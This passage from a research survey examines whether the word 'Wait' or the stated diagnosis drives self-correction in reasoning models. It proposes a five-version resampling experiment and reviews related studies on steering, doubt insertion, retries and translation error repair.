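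The experimenter would have to keep removing the signal throughout each rollout, because the model could otherwise compute it again from the faulty product or from the word "Wait". Removing a random direction of similar size would show how much of any change came from general damage. The doubt could return in rollouts where the experimenter had replaced it, so these would need the repeated removal described in the section on resampling. Without the signal, the model would rarely write "Wait" itself, so the inserted sentence might be off-policy and therefore have less effect.

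*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions* comes closest to this design. The researchers took answers that the models had proposed and then immediately begun to doubt. They either added a sentence after the answer or steered the model towards confidence at the answer's last token. The table shows the changes from each model's baseline, in per cent.

| Outcome and model | Neutral sentence added | Confident sentence added | Steering |
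|---|---|---|---|
| **Next word signals backtracking** | | | |
| Olmo 3 32B | +6.3 | −2.7 | −47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −3.4 | −13.9 | −70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −10.8 | −31.0 | −70.8 |
| **Reasoning ends within 128 tokens** | | | |
| Olmo 3 32B | +6.2 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +18.2 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +23.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

Steering was much better at preventing an immediate doubt, but adding a confident sentence was better at ending the reasoning. This may be because the sentence stays in the context, while steering acted on only one token. Much of the sentence's effect came from adding any sentence at all. Compared with the neutral sentence, the confident wording added 9 to 20 points, which is less than steering achieved in each model.

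Both the text and the internal state can therefore influence whether a model keeps reconsidering an answer. But the researchers changed the text before the doubt, not the doubt itself, and they didn't combine the added sentences with steering. The study leaves open whether a written doubt still leads to a revision when the signal behind it is gone.

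## Whether the diagnosis matters or only the interruption

Most of the experiments so far treat a backtracking sentence as a unit. Replacing "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication" removes both the interruption and the stated diagnosis, so losing either could explain a drop in correct answers. Any interruption might have made the model recheck its work, or the model might have redone the multiplication only because the sentence mentioned it.

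The distinction matters to anyone who reads traces to find out why a model changed course. If "Wait" alone causes the change, the diagnosis after it could be wrong without affecting anything that follows. A correction doesn't always need a diagnosis, since the correct diagnosis in the base-16 trace appeared long after the model had changed its method.

### Five versions of one sentence

An experimenter can separate the parts by continuing one prefix with five different sentences. In the pens example, the prefix ends with the wrong answer, "74 − 15 = 59".

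| Version | Next sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | "Wait, I made a mistake in the multiplication." |
| Interruption alone | "Wait." |
| False diagnosis | "Wait, I made a mistake in the subtraction." |
| Diagnosis alone | "The multiplication is wrong." |
| Unrelated continuation | "The question asks how many pens Mira has left." |

The model then completes each version of the trace many times. The experimenter records which calculation the model redoes first and its final answer. The next table gives the idealized predictions.

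| Version | Only the interruption matters | Only the diagnosis matters | The sentence has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rechecks every step, answers 69 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 |
| Interruption alone | Rechecks every step, answers 69 | Carries on, answers 59 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 |
| False diagnosis | Rechecks every step, answers 69 | Redoes 74 − 15, answers 59 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 |
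| Diagnosis alone | Carries on, answers 59 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 |
| Unrelated continuation | Carries on, answers 59 | Carries on, answers 59 | Redoes 7 × 12, answers 69 |

The last column is the common-cause account. The other two columns fit both the trigger and relay accounts.

Real results would be rates. Writing R for the share of rollouts that end with 69, three comparisons matter most:

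effect of naming the right step = R(original) − R(false diagnosis)

effect of interrupting = R(interruption alone) − R(unrelated)

interaction = [R(original) − R(interruption alone)] − [R(diagnosis alone) − R(unrelated)]

The cleanest is the one between the true and the false diagnosis, since those sentences differ in a single word. The interaction shows whether a diagnosis helps more when it follows "Wait". Suppose the five rates, in the order of the table, are 80%, 65%, 50%, 60% and 20%. Naming the right step is then worth 30 points and interrupting 45. The interaction is 15 − 40 = −25 points, so the two parts largely duplicate each other, and either would prompt most of the corrections. (With 100 rollouts per version, the interaction has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the experimenter would want several hundred.)

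The final answer alone can be misleading. After the false diagnosis, the model may redo the subtraction, find nothing wrong, and go back to the multiplication. It would still answer 69, but redoing the subtraction first would show that the diagnosis had directed it.

A bare "Wait" causes a different problem, because the model will often write its own diagnosis in the next sentence. If "Wait" alone works as well as the original sentence, the diagnosis may be unnecessary, or the model may have replaced it. To tell which, the experimenter would have to resample every later sentence that states a diagnosis, as in the repeated removal described earlier, while leaving the model free to recalculate.

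### Keeping the versions on-policy

Handwritten backtracking sentences would be easy to produce but off-policy, meaning the model didn't generate them. A handwritten true diagnosis also gives the model a hint, because the experimenter knows where the error is and the model may not.

It is better to sample about a thousand candidate sentences from the prefix and sort them into the five kinds with a language model rather than an embedding filter. Each kind should include several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. The sorting also has to exclude sentences that contain the revision itself, such as "Wait, 7 × 12 is 84".

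Some versions will be rare. A model that has located the error may almost never identify the wrong step, and a sentence that names an error usually begins with "Wait" or "Actually". The experimenter can look for prefixes from which the model writes all five versions often enough. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the experimenter chooses the prefix before the model writes the sentence, but the results then apply mainly to cases where the model is uncertain about what went wrong. If a version never appears, the experimenter has to write it by hand and should report that result separately.

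The existing studies each cover one or two of these comparisons.

### Doubts that name no error

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that expressing uncertainty matters more than any particular word. They collected failed mathematics traces from two Qwen3 base models, which seldom correct themselves. They cut each trace at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and had the model continue, either directly or after a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

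Expressions of doubt recovered around 15% of the failed traces, even though none of them identified an error. When no doubt was expressed, recovery fell almost to zero for traces cut at the 90% point. The wording of the doubt made little difference, although "Wait" did slightly better than "Hmm".

This is good evidence that a model can sometimes correct itself without a diagnosis from outside. It fits the gains that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found with a generic cue to reconsider. But the experiment compares a doubt only with no added sentence, so it lacks the unrelated continuation as a control. Near the end of a trace, any sentence that delays the answer might give the model another chance to correct itself. The study also didn't test a version with a diagnosis, so it can't show whether one would have helped more. And because every trace had failed, it can't show whether a doubt would harm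 traces that would otherwise have succeeded.

Kou and colleagues used a neutral control. They inserted either "Wait," or a filler such as "Next," and counted how often the model then changed a value. "Wait," led to no more changes than the filler. In a version of OLMo-3 trained to reason, the difference at the end of training was −1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. But AI judges labelled more of the same model's continuations as revisions after "Wait," than after the filler, by about 8 to 9 percentage points. The judges may have detected real revisions that the count missed, or they may have reacted to the style of the text. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive because the count of changed values failed a validity check.

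Kim and colleagues also banned nine words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", while two DeepSeek models worked on mathematics problems. Performance dropped by around 10%. The models sometimes used phrases such as "hold on" instead, which supports the view that no single word is essential. However, the ban also affected sentences that used "check" or "might" without expressing doubt about an earlier step.

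To prevent such substitutions, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct traces, written under an instruction not to express doubt. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 50.0% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These losses are large, but the researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on 800 ordinary traces. Each model could also solve its training problems without voicing doubt, so the traces probably taught it to reason more briefly in general. The ablation in *Backtracking is Decorative* halved the rate of backtracking without reducing accuracy, which suggests that something besides the missing doubts contributed to the losses here.

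The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments. Kim and colleagues hold that unexpressed uncertainty can't influence later text, because the model conditions only on the tokens it has written. But later tokens also draw on activations computed at earlier positions, so a state of doubt can have an effect without a word for it. The researchers then assume that, whenever the entropy H of the answer is above some level η, each expression of doubt lowers it by at least δ. If the model expresses doubt with probability at least ρ at each step, the expected number of steps before H reaches η is at most

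(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

where H₀ is the entropy at the start. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Low entropy also means only that the model is sure of its answer, and it can be sure of a wrong one.

The study's figures on false alarms are its most useful for the question of diagnosis. When four reasoning models voiced a doubt without an explicit sign of error, such as a contradiction, GPT-5 judged that they were on a wrong path only 24.4% of the time on average. By the break-even rule from the section on editing, doubts that accurate would have to help about three times as much at a mistake as they harm at a correct step. A diagnosis might improve these odds, since a specific claim like "the multiplication is wrong" is easier to check and dismiss than a general worry.

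### Adding a reason to a second attempt

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares retries with and without a diagnosis on the same 1,068 failures. The model recovered 18.5% of them when the retry included a diagnosis and 15.1% when it did not specify the type of error. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.010). On the test problems, the diagnosis-based retry recovered only 12.3% of failures.

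The paper also gives a reason diagnoses helped so little. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and in 51.6% of those it was the first step. At most about 16% of failures therefore had a correct beginning that a repair could keep. (The trace about Mira's pens isn't one of them, because its first equation is false.) In the rest, a repair means solving the whole problem again. The experiment comes close to comparing the original sentence with the interruption alone, except that the model makes a new attempt instead of continuing from a fixed prefix.

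In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference when they used diagnoses in training. Their model examines a finished attempt and writes a few points about what went wrong and what to do instead. With those points added to the prompt, the same model scores each token of its attempts at the original question, and training favours high-scoring tokens. At test time, the model receives no such points. The table shows results from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 2024 AIME and on WebShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks.

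| Feedback during training | AIME | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full reflection | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| Outcome only | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| None, just a retry | 65.8% | 54.2% |

Knowing the outcome added 1.4 and 2.6 points over a plain retry, and the full reflection added another 6.1 and 7.9. But 6.1 points on the AIME is only about two problems, and the reflections contain advice as well as a diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone may not explain the gain. The result is also about what diagnoses contribute to training, so it doesn't show what they do within a trace.

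### Repairing a step in a translation

Bao and Carpuat (2026) studied translation rather than mathematics in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* They used GPT-5.2 to find errors in the traces of two 8-billion-parameter models translating from English. In one trace, Qwen3-8B translated a chick's down into Spanish as "plumilla", a pen nib, and the mistake carried over into the final text.

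For each trace, the researchers added a doubt to the faulty sentence, removed the sentence, or left the trace alone and attached a note explaining the error, then had the model translate again. In a fourth version, they removed the sentence and had the model reason again from that point. The table gives the share of errors that disappeared, as ranges over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

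| Change | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt added to the faulty step | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Faulty step removed | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Note explaining the error | 21–32% | 64–82% |
| Step removed and reasoning regenerated | 50–62% | 52–70% |

In both models and all five languages, the explanatory note fixed more errors than the doubt did, by 11 to 30 percentage points. In Urdu and Cantonese, hardly any change helped Qwen3-8B, perhaps because it is too weak in those languages to act on a correct diagnosis.

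Doubts without a reason may still be useful. Except when the reasoning was regenerated, the model saw the edited trace in its prompt and had to return only the translation, so it couldn't respond to the doubt by checking anything. The same limitation makes doubts look weak in tests with forced answers. The regenerated version removes this limitation but also tells the model what the error was, so the model gets both a diagnosis and the chance to use it.

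The note also contains more than a diagnosis. According to the paper's appendix, it includes the faulty step, the relevant source text, an explanation of the problem, and an instruction not to repeat the error. The main text instead describes it as a hint that supplies the reference translation of the phrase. Some of the flagged errors weren't errors, as bilingual annotators confirmed 93.1% of a sample for Urdu but only 50.0% for Spanish. Removing an error didn't necessarily improve the translation either. Regenerating the reasoning lowered Ministral's quality scores in every language.

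The study has rough counterparts to two of the five versions, the doubt without a reason and the diagnosis without an interruption. It has no false diagnosis, and its doubt comes before the faulty step instead of after it.

### Eliciting a fuller reflection

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, distinguish checking for an error from explaining its cause and from changing strategy. In one of their traces, DeepSeek-R1 does all three. It finds a contradiction, since a triangle with area 81 can't contain a quadrilateral with area 288. It then explains that the coordinates in the problem are only for drawing the figure, and writes "Let me start over." An experimenter could test whether the explanation mattered by removing it and leaving the contradiction in place.

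Such explanations are rare. When the models checked their work after giving an answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to analyze the cause, consider what it might have done differently, and adjust its strategy. The model then corrected 43 of the 62, or 69.3%.

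This rate is much higher than in the other studies, but the intervention added far more than a diagnosis. The model also received instructions, worked examples and more text to reason in. It may also have learned that it had failed from being asked to explain the failure. And all 62 traces were failures, so a new attempt would have fixed some of them by chance. If the model could solve these problems half the time, a plain retry would correct about 31. The paper reports no plain-retry control, and Chen and colleagues say that the experiment does not isolate the contribution of each kind of reflection.

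Using ten questions, they also estimated how much individual steps matter. They replaced a step with an incompatible or corrupted one, regenerated the rest of the trace, and checked whether the answer was still correct. From this they calculated a probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is high when the original step leads to a correct answer and the altered step leads to a wrong one. The average was 0.41 in the original traces and 0.88 after they pruned low-scoring steps. The rise is partly automatic, because removing low scores raises an average.

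This method is close to resampling, but it is unsuitable for isolating the effect of a diagnosis because it replaces sentences with incompatible alternatives. An incompatible alternative to "I made a mistake in the multiplication" would be "The multiplication is right", which could mislead the model, whereas a neutral replacement would only withhold the diagnosis. The experiment also doesn't test the parts of a backtracking sentence separately.

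### What to keep from a failed attempt

A related question is what information a model needs about an attempt it has abandoned. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve puzzles by taking a step, finishing, or returning to an earlier step with a stated reason. They describe three ways the software can continue after a return: delete the failed branch, keep the model's backtracking action in the text, or replace the branch with a short summary of why it failed.

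The results compare only models with and without the summary. Summaries notably raised the share of 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles solved, and the best model with summaries solved 82%. A model trained only on successful solutions solved 65%, but that gap includes the benefit of learning to backtrack at all. The study reports no separate results for keeping the backtracking action, so it doesn't show whether a summary is better than a fuller record.

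The summary also lists the first step of the failed branch and the step that broke the rules, so the model could avoid repeating a move without using the stated reason for the failure. The models were also trained on this format, including extra examples of how to continue after a summary. The finding therefore shows that a model can learn to use such a record, but not that an ordinary reasoning model uses the diagnoses it writes.

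*Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did compare a summary with the full record. Its agent, also trained for the purpose, can return a game to an earlier state and write down what it learned. With up to three attempts, the agent won 95.3% of Minesweeper games when it kept its summary and 69.7% when it kept the raw text of the failed branch. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the figures were 93.7% and 87.2%. The raw text contains the evidence of what went wrong, so stating the lesson seems to help more than just having that evidence available. But a failed attempt at Minesweeper reveals new facts about the board, whereas a diagnosis of an arithmetic error contains nothing the model couldn't work out from the problem.

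### The missing false diagnosis

None of these studies starts from the same prefix and gives a model a true diagnosis in some rollouts and a false one in others. Liu and colleagues examined reflections that failed to help and found that 35% misidentified the cause, while 42% gave only generic advice, such as to check the arithmetic. Those reflections may have failed because the problems were hard, which would also make a correct diagnosis less likely.

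Zhou and colleagues inserted false doubts only where the model already had the right answer. Their results can't show whether a model that has made a real error needs to know where the error is, or would find it just as often after a doubt that pointed to the wrong step.

Running the test on one prefix, with 100 rollouts for each of the five versions, would take about a million tokens at the trace lengths in *Thought Anchors*. That is roughly a thirtieth of the number needed to resample a whole trace.
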